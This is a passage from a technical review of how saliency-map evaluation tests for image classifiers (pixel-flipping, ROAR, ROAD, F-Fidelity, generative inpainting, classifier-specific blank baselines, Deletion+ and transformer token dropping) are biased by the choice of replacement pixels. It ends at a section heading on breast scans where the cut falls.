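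In the linear model, the best map was the one that used the same baseline as the test. Blücher and colleagues checked whether this also happens with a real network. They calculated Shapley values with each of four replacements, then scored every version in four tests, one for each replacement. The version that matched the test came first in three of the tests and was within 0.002 SRG of the winner in the fourth.

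The size of the advantage from matching baselines varied. In the test with simple inpainting, Shapley values calculated with the same inpainting scored 0.47, and those calculated with the mean colour scored 0.40. Both scores beat LRP (0.35) and the gradient map (0.25), so matching the baseline didn't decide those comparisons. But the difference of 0.07 is larger than many gaps between competing methods, such as LRP's lead of 0.05 over SmoothGrad.

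The results for VMamba in Kakati and Puhan's preprint don't follow this rule. They used mean-colour replacement to tune their method, MambaLIFT, on 1,000 ImageNet images. MambaLIFT explains the difference between the logits of the photograph and a reference image, so it needs a baseline of its own, as integrated gradients does. The scores are ABPC values, measured in logits:

| Reference image used by the map | Integrated gradients | MambaLIFT, best setting |
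|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.32 | 3.83 |
| Blurred photograph | 2.11 | 3.74 |
| Average over four noise images | 2.52 | 4.10 |

Integrated gradients did by far the worst with the mean-colour reference, even though that reference matches the test exactly. Averaging over four references may have helped by smoothing out errors in the individual maps, but the single blurred reference also did much better than the mean colour.

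Kakati and Puhan may also have weakened the advantage of matching by ranking pixels on the absolute size of their scores. A pixel whose replacement would *raise* the logit could then come first. In the three-pixel example with a grey baseline, this would change the matching map's order from 1-2-3 to 3-1-2, and its mean score from 2.30, the best possible, to 3.05, close to the worst. However, they ranked pixels this way for all references, so it doesn't explain why the mean colour did so much worse than the others.

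### A lead that depends on the replacement

Whether MambaLIFT beat its main competitor, MambaLRP, also depended on the choice of reference. On the tuning images, MambaLIFT scored slightly below MambaLRP's best score of 3.85 with a mean-colour or blurred reference, and above it only with noise. Kakati and Puhan chose the noise reference because it had the highest score in the mean-colour test and then compared the two methods on 1,000 new images.

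Using new images is good practice because it prevents them from choosing settings that happen to suit particular photographs. But the main comparison used mean-colour replacement, as the tuning did, so the settings may still favour that replacement. They also tuned MambaLRP this way, but it had only one setting to adjust, while MambaLIFT had two.

On the new images, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 for the smaller VMamba model, a lead of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). For the larger model, the lead was 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16). Under blurred replacement, the interval for the lead was 0.003 to 0.118 for the smaller model and −0.029 to 0.087 for the larger one. Kakati and Puhan don't claim superiority there, and they had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.10 as unimportant.

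The ABPC, which is meant to make results less dependent on the replacement, didn't preserve this lead. Larger differences were more robust. MambaLIFT beat integrated gradients with the same noise references by 1.62 on the smaller model under mean colour, and by 1.18 to 1.34 under blur.

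## Does retraining the classifier remove the problem?

If a classifier performs poorly on altered images because its training included none, one remedy is to train it on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which trains a new network on altered photographs before measuring its accuracy. The new network has been trained on images with replacement pixels, but it isn't the network that the saliency map explains.

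### How ROAR works

1. Train a classifier on the original photographs.
2. Use it to compute a saliency map for every training and test photograph.
3. Replace the top-ranked share of the pixels in each photograph with the mean colour.
4. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training set, starting from random weights.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set. Lower accuracy means a better map.

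Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of 101 dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). They removed the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels and trained five networks on each altered dataset. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels and repeated the test keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, which required 540 altered datasets and about 2,700 training runs.

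The best argument for retraining comes from tests that replaced pixels at random. The ImageNet classifier was 76.68% accurate on intact photographs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but classifiers retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was still there, so the original classifier failed mainly because of the replacement pixels.

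### Losing to random ordering

Several popular methods did worse than random ordering under ROAR. These are the ImageNet results at the most extreme setting, with the second test alongside:

| Ranking | Accuracy after removing the top 90% | Accuracy after keeping only the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordering | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
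| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |

SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both beat random ordering by a wide margin on all three datasets, while ordinary SmoothGrad mostly didn't beat it. Hooker and colleagues write that the first three methods in the table lost to random ordering at every removal level, but one of them, guided backpropagation, was slightly ahead at 10% removal on all three datasets.

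In the right-hand column, by contrast, integrated gradients' top tenth of the pixels was more useful than a random tenth, while VarGrad's was less useful. On Food-101 and Birdsnap, VarGrad beat random ordering in this test but still trailed integrated gradients. Hooker and colleagues set this test aside because it separated the methods less clearly.

The poor showing in the first test comes partly from the sign of the scores, which the gradient ranking here kept, unlike the usual gradient map. Removing pixels from the highest score down leaves those with large negative scores until last. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) points out that such pixels are often highly informative. A patch of fur that two breeds share may count against the correct breed because it is stronger evidence for the other one. Once the better evidence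 is removed, a retrained network can use that patch to recognise the correct breed.

Hooker and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they squared the scores, which ranks pixels by absolute size, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did slightly better than random ordering. The claim that these methods are no better than chance therefore depends partly on how negative scores are ranked.

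### A different network can use different evidence

In one special case, ROAR would measure the lost information defined earlier. Suppose the original classifier were perfect, so that its output $f_c(X)$ equalled the true probability of class $c$ given the photograph. Its expected score given only the kept pixels would then be

$$v_c = \mathbb{E}\big[P(c \mid X) \mid X_K = x_K\big] = P(c \mid X_K = x_K)$$

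An ideal retrained network would output the same probability, because it sees only the kept pixels. This is true only if the original classifier makes perfect use of the photograph and the choice of pixels carries no information about the class, and neither condition holds in practice.

A classifier might recognise the Greater Swiss Mountain dog only by its head, and a faithful map would then highlight the head. If we remove the heads from the training photographs, a new network can learn to recognise the dog by its coat. Its accuracy may hardly fall, so ROAR would give the faithful map a bad score. For this reason, *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing reference images for saliency methods, notes that ROAR is more an indicator of the key features in the dataset. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*,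 suspect that this is why ROAR rated common methods below random ordering.

Redundancy among pixels can hide much of the effect of removing them. In a separate ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy didn't drop for integrated gradients or guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were removed.

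Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that redundancy can keep accuracy high. They defend ROAR with artificial data in which only four of 16 features carry the signal that determines the label. They rank the other twelve first, which they consider the worst possible ranking. A linear model's accuracy falls quickly as they remove these features without retraining, but stays level until all twelve are gone if they retrain it.

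All 16 features share a common source of noise. The original model generally gives the 12 features non-zero weights because they help it subtract this noise from the other four. It therefore relies on them, although a retrained model can manage without them. The ranking is a bad description of where the label's signal is, but it is partly right about the original model.

Hooker and colleagues consider a *drop* in accuracy more conclusive, because the removed pixels were then very likely informative to the original model. This inference is also unreliable. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, with two random rankings. Retrained networks were 62.0% accurate when 90% of the pixels were removed at scattered positions, but 5.3% accurate when the same area was removed as a single random rectangle. Neither ranking used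 the classifier, so the difference came only from how the removed pixels were arranged.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing saliency maps, which made the removed pixels clump together. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, although some differences were small. The blurring didn't use the classifier, so it couldn't have added information about it.

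That doesn't prove the blurred maps were less faithful, because blurring can improve a map's ranking by removing noise, even though it can't add information. The random rectangle is better evidence that ROAR favours compact holes. This bias may also help explain VarGrad's success, since Hooker and colleagues observed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects.

### How the mask gives away the class

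The other condition fails because the pixels are removed according to the map, and the map depends on the photograph. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* with a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so the test erases it. But a retrained network can still get every answer right by using the position of the hole. Accuracy then stays high, which gives the good map a bad score.

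To analyse this, they use mutual information, written $I(A; B)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side is the information about the class in the altered image, which limits the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the information the image adds once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would add once the altered image is known.

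In the left-or-right example, the class carries one bit of information and the mask reveals all of it, so the second term is 1. The remaining pixels add nothing, so the first term is 0. If the hole has a conspicuous colour, the mask can be recovered from the altered image, so the third term is 0. The altered image therefore still reveals the full bit, entirely through the shape of the hole.

Rong and colleagues measured how much class information the masks leak on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 on black-and-white images of the masks, with none of the photographs' pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for one trained on the full photographs. They also trained a small network to identify the replaced pixels, and it made almost no mistakes when the replacement was the mean colour.

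The leak keeps accuracy high, which makes a map look worse in MoRF and better in LeRF. The smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked last of four related methods in MoRF and first in LeRF.

### ROAD: hide the hole and skip the retraining

To stop the leak, Rong and colleagues make the hole hard to find. Their method, noisy linear imputation, assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

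$$x_p = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q \in D_p} x_q + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{q \in G_p} x_q$$

Here $D_p$ contains the four direct neighbours of pixel $p$ and $G_p$ the four diagonal ones. Each direct neighbour gets twice the weight of a diagonal one, and the weights add up to 1. If the direct neighbours average 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets (4 × 0.6)/6 + (4 × 0.3)/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, each has its own equation, and a computer solves the equations together. Rong and colleagues then add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 so that a network can't learn to spot pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

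The small detection network made far more mistakes on these images. Rong and colleagues also found that retraining no longer changed the ranking of methods much, so they left retraining out of their test, which they call ROAD, for "remove and debias". It took 33 seconds per saliency method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR on the same hardware. Because ROAD uses the original network rather than a retrained one, its results apply to the classifier being explained.

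The evidence comes from rank correlations between the orderings that different versions of the test give to eight saliency methods. A correlation of 1 means the orderings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Versions compared | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food-101, mean colour | Food-101, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
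| MoRF and LeRF, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Retrained and not, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained and not, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last two rows support dropping the retraining on both datasets. The second row, which describes ROAD as people actually run it, is less encouraging. The two removal orders agreed fairly well on CIFAR-10's tiny images, but this agreement disappeared on Food-101's larger photographs, where the orders agreed less than they did with the mean colour. Rong and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the methods' curves were very close together, and add that perfect agreement between the orders may not be desirable.

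Even when the rankings are similar, the imputed images can still differ from those the original network was trained on. With the smoothed integrated gradients maps on CIFAR-10, removing the top 10% of the pixels left 67.7% accuracy without retraining and 69.7% with it. Removing 90% left 24.6% and 60.4%. A network that hasn't been retrained still performs poorly when most of the image consists of averages, and inpainting by generative models is one attempt to reduce this problem.

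Filling in the removed pixels so that the removal is harder to detect also doesn't stop the test from favoring compact removed regions. When Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with ROAD, blurring improved the average score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### Training once on random masks

Brocki and Chung train one network on a mixture of ordinary photographs and photographs with random holes, then compute and test the saliency maps on that same network. They call this feature perturbation augmentation. The holes don't depend on any saliency map, so training can't teach the network to associate their shape with a class.

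For ImageNet and Food-101, the algorithm sets some pixels to zero in about half of the training batches. It picks a rate between 0 and 30% for each of these batches and occasionally adds squares of zeros up to ten pixels wide. This lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food-101.

Brocki and Chung scored the maps by the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, using logits. These are some of the Food-101 results:

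| Map | Ordinary training | Training with random holes |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordering | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |

SmoothGrad-Squared scored best with ordinary training, but the signed maps were far ahead on the network trained with holes. The signed maps' LeRF curves explain much of this difference. A signed map ranks evidence *against* the predicted class lowest, so removing those pixels first should raise the logit. The logit did rise on the network trained with holes, but on the ordinary network it fell from the start, presumably because the damage from the zeros outweighed the benefit of removing that evidence.

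This is to be expected if the augmentation suppresses replacement artefacts, but there was no known correct ranking to check it against. SmoothGrad times input may also have an advantage because it and the test both use a baseline of zero. Training with zeros may also have changed the network so that such maps are more accurate for it.

The method assumes that training a network on images with random holes prepares it for holes chosen by a map. Brocki and Chung acknowledge that the method can only be expected to protect against random alterations, and they suggest adding adversarial training, which exposes the network to changes designed to fool it. The test result applies to the classifier being explained only if that classifier was trained this way, so the result is little evidence about a network already trained without holes.

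### Fine-tuning a copy

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) is designed for existing networks. It fine-tunes a copy of the trained classifier, continuing its training for a while on images with random holes. The same copy can be used to test every saliency method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

The test also limits how much it removes. If the map's top-ranked set contains $s$ of an image's $N$ pixels, the test removes a random selection from that set, of size

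$$n = \min(\alpha s, \beta N)$$

$\alpha$ is the share of the set to remove, and $\beta$ is the largest share of the image that was missing during fine-tuning. For example, if an image has 50,176 pixels, the top-ranked set is half of them, $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.1, then $\alpha s$ is 12,544 pixels, but the cap reduces this to about 5,018. The score is the loss of accuracy after removing that many pixels, averaged over many random selections. A second score measures the same loss when the pixels are removed from outside the top-ranked set.

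The cap keeps the number of missing pixels within the range seen in fine-tuning, but their arrangement can still differ. Fine-tuning can remove pixels from anywhere in the image, while the test removes them only from the region that the map ranks highest. If that region is small, most of it disappears at once.

Zheng and colleagues validated the test more directly than the other papers did. They added more and more random noise to a saliency map, until it was pure noise. If the original map is at all faithful, the noisier versions should be less so, so the correct order is known. They checked whether each test recovered that order. The table gives the rank correlations for removing top-ranked pixels, where −1 means the test recovered the order perfectly and a positive value means that noisier maps tended to score better.

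| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.63 |
| Random selection, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in every column. But randomly selecting pixels alone gave a perfect result in three of the four columns, so the table's only evidence for fine-tuning is Grad-CAM with CIFAR-100, where F-Fidelity was far from perfect. When the tests kept the top-ranked pixels instead, all four recovered the correct order.

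On CIFAR-100, plain removal ranked noisy Grad-CAM maps above clean ones. This fits the earlier finding about scattered pixels, since noise breaks up Grad-CAM's smooth blobs. ROAR's failure is harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues suspect leakage through the mask or problems with retraining. If ROAR simply gave better scores to compact holes, it should have ranked the clean Grad-CAM maps higher, although Grad-CAM was also the method for which Song and colleagues got inconclusive results.

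F-Fidelity's result applies to the original classifier only indirectly, because the test measures the accuracy of a fine-tuned copy, while the saliency map explains the original. The test assumes that fine-tuning trained the copy to handle missing pixels without changing which parts of a photograph it relies on.

### Retraining only the last layer

Cai and colleagues' main test keeps the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest, and fine-tunes only the network's final layer, which turns internal features into class scores. A second test removes pixels by the absolute size of their saliency scores. The area between the two accuracy curves gives a single number for each map. With a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training time, the main test is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

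Since the earlier layers stay frozen, the result applies to most of the original classifier, though not to its final decision rule. But those layers don't adapt to the altered images, so a false edge at the border of a hole still produces the same false features, and the new final layer can only learn to give them less weight. That layer could also learn to infer the class from the shape of the hole, which would inflate a map's score in a test that keeps its top pixels.

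To validate their tests, Cai and colleagues checked whether the rankings matched the order they expected from theory, with integrated gradients first, SmoothGrad second and the plain gradient last. The tests gave that order on three small datasets and on an ImageNet ResNet-50, where the scores were 21.5, 9.6 and 2.8. However, they expected integrated gradients to win partly because it has an explicit baseline, and their tests use the same baseline to replace pixels. As the earlier experiments with matching baselines showed, this could give integrated gradients an advantage unrelated to its other merits.

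On a Swin transformer, another ImageNet classifier, the scores did not follow the expected order. Integrated gradients scored only 3.3, while SmoothGrad scored 14.4. Cai and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of integrated gradients. For the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, for example, the method gives both inputs a score of zero at the point (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), although changing either input alone would change the output. They may well be right, but when ROAR's results contradicted the same theory, they concluded that the test was at fault. Agreement with theory therefore can't show that the new tests are sound.

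## Can a better replacement remove the problem?

Retraining adapts the classifier to the altered images. Researchers have also tried adapting the images to the classifier, by filling the holes with something that an ordinary classifier can handle. Picard and colleagues require such a replacement to remove as much information as possible from the region it covers and to keep the altered image close to what the classifier saw in training. None of the existing baselines they tested met both requirements.

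### Why the two demands conflict

Picard and colleagues treat shrinking logits as the sign that a baseline has removed information from the image. Among their eleven baselines, the ones that shrank the logits more also moved the network's features farther from those of the nearest training image.

With simple replacements, some conflict between erasing the original content and fitting the rest of the image is unavoidable. A patch chosen without regard to the photograph erases what was there but rarely fits its surroundings. Making it fit requires calculating it from those surroundings, so it repeats any information they contain about the missing content.

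Part of the conflict, however, comes from how they measure removal. Imagine a perfect inpainter, a program that fills each hole with a random draw from everything that could be there, in the right proportions. If the test places the holes at random, the filled images $\tilde{X}$ have exactly the same distribution as real photographs $X$. For any quantity $h$ calculated from the logits, it follows that

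$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(f(\tilde{X}))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[h(f(X))\big]$$

A perfect inpainter wouldn't change the average size of the logits, so it would score zero for removal even if it replaced every pixel. Yet the new image would contain nothing of the original, and with 1,000 equally common classes, the average probability of the original class would be about 0.001. Shrinking logits are therefore a reasonable sign of removal when the replacement is a blank patch, but not when it is realistic. The equation is exact only for random holes, and holes selected using a saliency map depend on the photograph.

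### Blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and a parameter $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Anything much wider than the filter survives. A pattern of waves that repeats every $\lambda$ pixels keeps this fraction of its contrast:

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

A blur with $\sigma = 3$, which Samek and colleagues used in 2015, keeps 17% of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels and 90% in one that repeats every 40 pixels. This blur would remove the texture of a dog's fur but leave the markings on its coat, which helps explain why the curves for blur were so flat.

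Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise photographs that were blurred more strongly, with $\sigma = 10$ and a filter 21 pixels wide. That filter covers less than a tenth of the image's width. A much wider filter would leave less to recognise, but the patch would approach a flat colour and the sharp borders would return.

Blur therefore mainly tests whether a map finds the fine detail that the classifier uses. A map that correctly highlights snow would get little credit, because blurred snow is still white.

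### Inpainting from neighbouring pixels

Classical inpainting fills a hole by extending the surrounding colours into it, without using a model trained on other images. Noisy linear imputation, which Rong and colleagues use in ROAD, works similarly.

In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues compared occlusion, integrated gradients and LRP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visible artefacts. The curve for integrated gradients fell fastest at first and then stalled. In their example, the photograph of the Greater Swiss Mountain dog had lost most of its score after 10% of the pixels were replaced, but it looked almost intact. They conclude that integrated gradients had in effect built an adversarial example by finding the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but not the whole pattern that mattered. Occlusion and LRP lowered the score steadily until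 the evidence for the class had disappeared.

Many tiny changes can have this effect if they all push the score the same way. If $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change that inpainting makes there, the logit changes by roughly

$$\Delta S \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Ten percent of a 224 × 224 image is about 5,018 pixels. If replacing each one lowered the logit by 0.002, the logit would fall by about 10, enough to change almost any prediction. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.14. A map made from gradients probably selects pixels whose changes tend to add up.

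An inpainted image can look natural to a person and still be unlike the images the classifier was trained on. The steep start of the curve reflects a real sensitivity of the network, but lost information can explain little of it, because the neighbouring pixels still show roughly what the missing ones contained.

### Generative inpainting

A generative inpainter has learned from a large collection of images what tends to appear next to what. A diffusion model, for example, starts with random noise in the hole and turns it into image content in small steps, guided by the visible pixels. This comes closest to the perfect inpainter. In principle, one could use it to estimate $v$, the expected score given only the pixels kept, by averaging over several fills:

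$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x_K, z_j)$$

Here $z_j$ is the $j$-th content generated for the hole. A single fill can be far from the average, since a hole over the dog's head might be filled with the head of another breed. But averaging takes a lot of computation. With 100 removal steps, 1,000 photographs and ten fills per step, testing one saliency method would require a million inpainted images.

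*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) used a generative inpainter to make saliency maps rather than to test them. The inpainter replaced blurring, noise or grey in three existing attribution methods. All three then produced more plausible altered images and depended less on their settings. They also scored better on object localisation, deletion and a saliency metric, with photographs from both ImageNet and Places365. The better localisation is evidence that the maps are plausible, not that they are faithful to the classifier.

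*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses inpainting in its removal test. It fills whole patches with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, because single-pixel holes are out-of-distribution for the generator. The paper treats the score of random ordering as a lower bound and measures how far above it established saliency methods score. This gap was larger with inpainting than with the other replacements. On a vision transformer, the inpainting results agreed with those for blur and the mean colour, which the paper attributes to the transformer being more robust to out-of-distribution images.

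A greater distance from random ordering is encouraging, but it may partly reflect how easily the generator can fill different holes. Randomly chosen patches usually have visible neighbours, so the generator can restore them well and the score stays high. If a map's ordering removes one solid block, the generator has fewer clues, so the block could lower the score more than scattered patches even if it had been placed at random.

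In medical images, researchers can choose what the inpainter puts in. *IBO* (2024) uses a diffusion model to fill holes in microscope images of tissue with realistic non-cancerous tissue. This gives removal a clear meaning, because the test compares suspicious tissue with healthy tissue and the diffusion model shouldn't paint a tumour back in. There is no equally obvious neutral replacement for a dog in a photograph.

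*IBO* reports that its filled images were perceptually closer to the originals than those made with other replacements, and that its ranking of saliency methods was closer to a "ground truth" ranking. That ranking is based on how well each method's maps overlap with a reference region, so it again measures plausibility.

### The husky in the snow

Picard and colleagues object to inpainting even when the result looks perfect. In their version of a well-known example, a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves recognises a husky only by the snow in the background. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the test removes it. The inpainter then fills the hole with more snow, which restores the evidence, and the score doesn't fall. If a map ranks the dog first, the inpainter may replace the dog with snow, which adds evidence for a husky.

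To see how this affects a comparison between maps, suppose the score equals the share of the image that shows snow. Snow covers 60% of the photograph and the dog 40%. We remove 30% of the image in three ways, and the inpainter always paints snow.

| What the test removes | Score with a grey fill | Score with the inpainter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Only snow | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Half snow, half dog | 0.45 | 0.75 |
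| Only dog | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The inpainter makes the snow look irrelevant, but the faithful map still gets the best (lowest) score because painting snow raises all three scores by the same 0.30. This result depends on the score rising in proportion to the snow. If the classifier's score reached its maximum once half of the image showed snow, all three inpainted images would get the same score, and the test couldn't distinguish the maps.

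Picard and colleagues show a similar failure with a diffusion model. One map selected random pixels and another selected a structured region, but the model reconstructed much the same scene from both, which would give the two maps similar deletion scores. They also point out that such a score depends on the inpainter as well as the classifier.

Someone who wants to measure lost information can defend the flat curve as correct. If half of the snow is still visible, the missing part was almost certainly snow too, so $v$ stays close to the original score. The dispute is about what removal should mean. Inpainting measures how much the score changes when the contents of the hole have to be guessed, whereas Picard and colleagues want to know whether the classifier uses those contents. The two questions have different answers whenever one part of an image predicts another, as they did for the dog's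 missing eye.

Replacing the whole dog with snow is harder to defend. Photographs in a collection like ImageNet usually have a subject, so a perfect inpainter would often put an animal back. An inpainter that tends to fill the gap with empty background gives a biased estimate of $v$ and is misleading about what the classifier uses.

### A blank image for each classifier

Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement shouldn't depend on the photograph but should depend on the classifier, since a patch that looks empty to people can still be evidence to a network. They therefore search for an image that produces no features in the network's penultimate layer, the one just before the class scores:

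$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \right\|_2^2$$

Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. In the formula, $r$ contains the strengths and $\varphi$ the positions, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts them into pixels, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its penultimate layer. The method fixes the strengths at their average over the dataset, so that the image has the same mix of coarse and fine detail as typical photographs. The optimiser adjusts only the positions.

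If the features reach zero, the last layer, with weights $W$ and biases $b$, returns $W \cdot 0 + b = b$, so the logits equal the biases.

Picard and colleagues made such images for nine networks, and they differed greatly. What counted as blank depended heavily on the network's architecture, its training data and how the training images were varied. On the ResNet-50, the new baseline removed more information by their measure than existing baselines did, while staying closer to the training data.

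The result for removal is partly built in. They measure removal by how far the logits shrink, and an image with zero features reduces the logits to the biases. The result for familiarity is less automatic. If $h_i$ stands for the features of training image $i$, the distance from a perfectly blank image to its nearest neighbour is

$$\min_i \| h_i - 0 \| = \min_i \| h_i \|$$

This is the size of the smallest feature vector in the training set. It limits how strange the blank image can be, but the limit may be loose, because a network might never produce features near zero for a real photograph.

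Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best image. Each network also needs its own image, so a comparison between two networks would use two different replacements. The image is blank only as a whole. A piece of it pasted over a dog's head still has borders, and nothing in the objective ensures that the network ignores the piece. The paper evaluates the baseline by its position on the trade-off and doesn't check whether pixel-flipping with it ranks maps of known quality correctly. The paper also doesn't rule out inpainting permanently, since more reliable versions may appear.

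### Discounting strange images

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, doubt that inpainting can guarantee familiar images, however plausible they look. They keep the ordinary replacement and instead give less weight to the classifier's output when the altered image is strange. Their score, Deletion+, multiplies each probability by an "inlier score" $s$ between 0 and 1:

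$$\text{Deletion+} = \int_0^1 p(c \mid x_\theta)\, s(x_\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here $x_\theta$ is the image after the test has removed a share $\theta$ of its pixels. To calculate the inlier score $s$, a separately trained network measures how closely the image's features match the best-fitting class. This similarity is then rescaled so that the original photograph scores 1 and an all-grey image scores 0. If their similarities are 0.8 and 0.2, an altered image with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.5. Training this network on ImageNet took 144 hours on four GPUs.

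Qiu and colleagues used the same inlier score to improve RISE, by discounting the strange images that RISE produces while making a map. They call the new version RISE+. These are some of their results, where lower is better:

| Photographs and classifier | Deletion, RISE | Deletion, RISE+ | Deletion+, RISE | Deletion+, RISE+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.075 | 0.070 |
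| Pascal VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.120 | 0.083 |
| Pascal VOC, VGG-16 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.072 | 0.059 |

On Pascal VOC, a smaller dataset with 20 classes, RISE+ clearly loses under ordinary deletion but clearly wins under Deletion+. Deletion+ may be the more accurate metric, but it favours RISE+ and uses the same inlier score. A similar problem arises when a saliency map and its test share a baseline.

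The formula can also reward a map for producing stranger images. Suppose the classifier gives the same probability, 0.4, to altered images from two maps, but one image has an inlier score of 0.9 and the other 0.3. They add 0.36 and 0.12 to their maps' curves, and since lower is better, the map that made the stranger image gets the better result. Multiplying by $s$ corrects a probability that is too high because the image is strange, but it makes the error worse if strangeness has already made the probability too low. Dividing the integral by the total of the inlier scores would turn it into a weighted average and remove this reward.

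The inlier score can also be low because an image has lost information, even if the image isn't unusual. An ordinary photograph of an empty lawn may match none of the classes well, so an altered image could get a low score because the object is gone.

### Removing patches without replacing them

Dropping tokens from a vision transformer avoids the need to choose replacement pixels. Jain and colleagues use a network that represents a 224 × 224 image as 196 tokens, one for each patch of 16 × 16 pixels. They delete the tokens for the removed region before the first attention layer, and the remaining tokens keep their original positions. If the region covers only part of a patch, they drop the whole token.

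Masking the attention has the same purpose. In an attention layer, each token collects information from the others, and a softmax determines the share that comes from each. If $u_{ij}$ is the raw score that token $i$ gives to token $j$, the share is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{u_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{u_{ik}}}$$

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) sets the raw scores of removed tokens to a large negative number in every attention layer, which makes their attention shares practically zero. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Masking the first token raises the other two shares to 0.73 and 0.27. Because the removed tokens are masked, no black or grey patch contributes anything.

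A convolutional network has no equivalent. Its filters have fixed weights, and each output is a sum $b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ over all the pixels under the filter. Leaving out the term for a missing pixel gives the same sum as setting $x_i$ to zero, which in a normalised image means painting the pixel the mean colour, grey.

A transformer trained on complete images has never received a partial set of tokens, so missing tokens could still confuse it. Jain and colleagues checked this by training a second ViT-S with half of the patches dropped at random. As they removed more patches, the two transformers changed their predictions at similar rates, whereas the same kind of training made a large difference to the ResNet-50. The test of LIME maps also gave similar results on both transformers. This is good evidence that ViT-S needs no retraining for such a test, though other transformers might.

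### A test on breast scans

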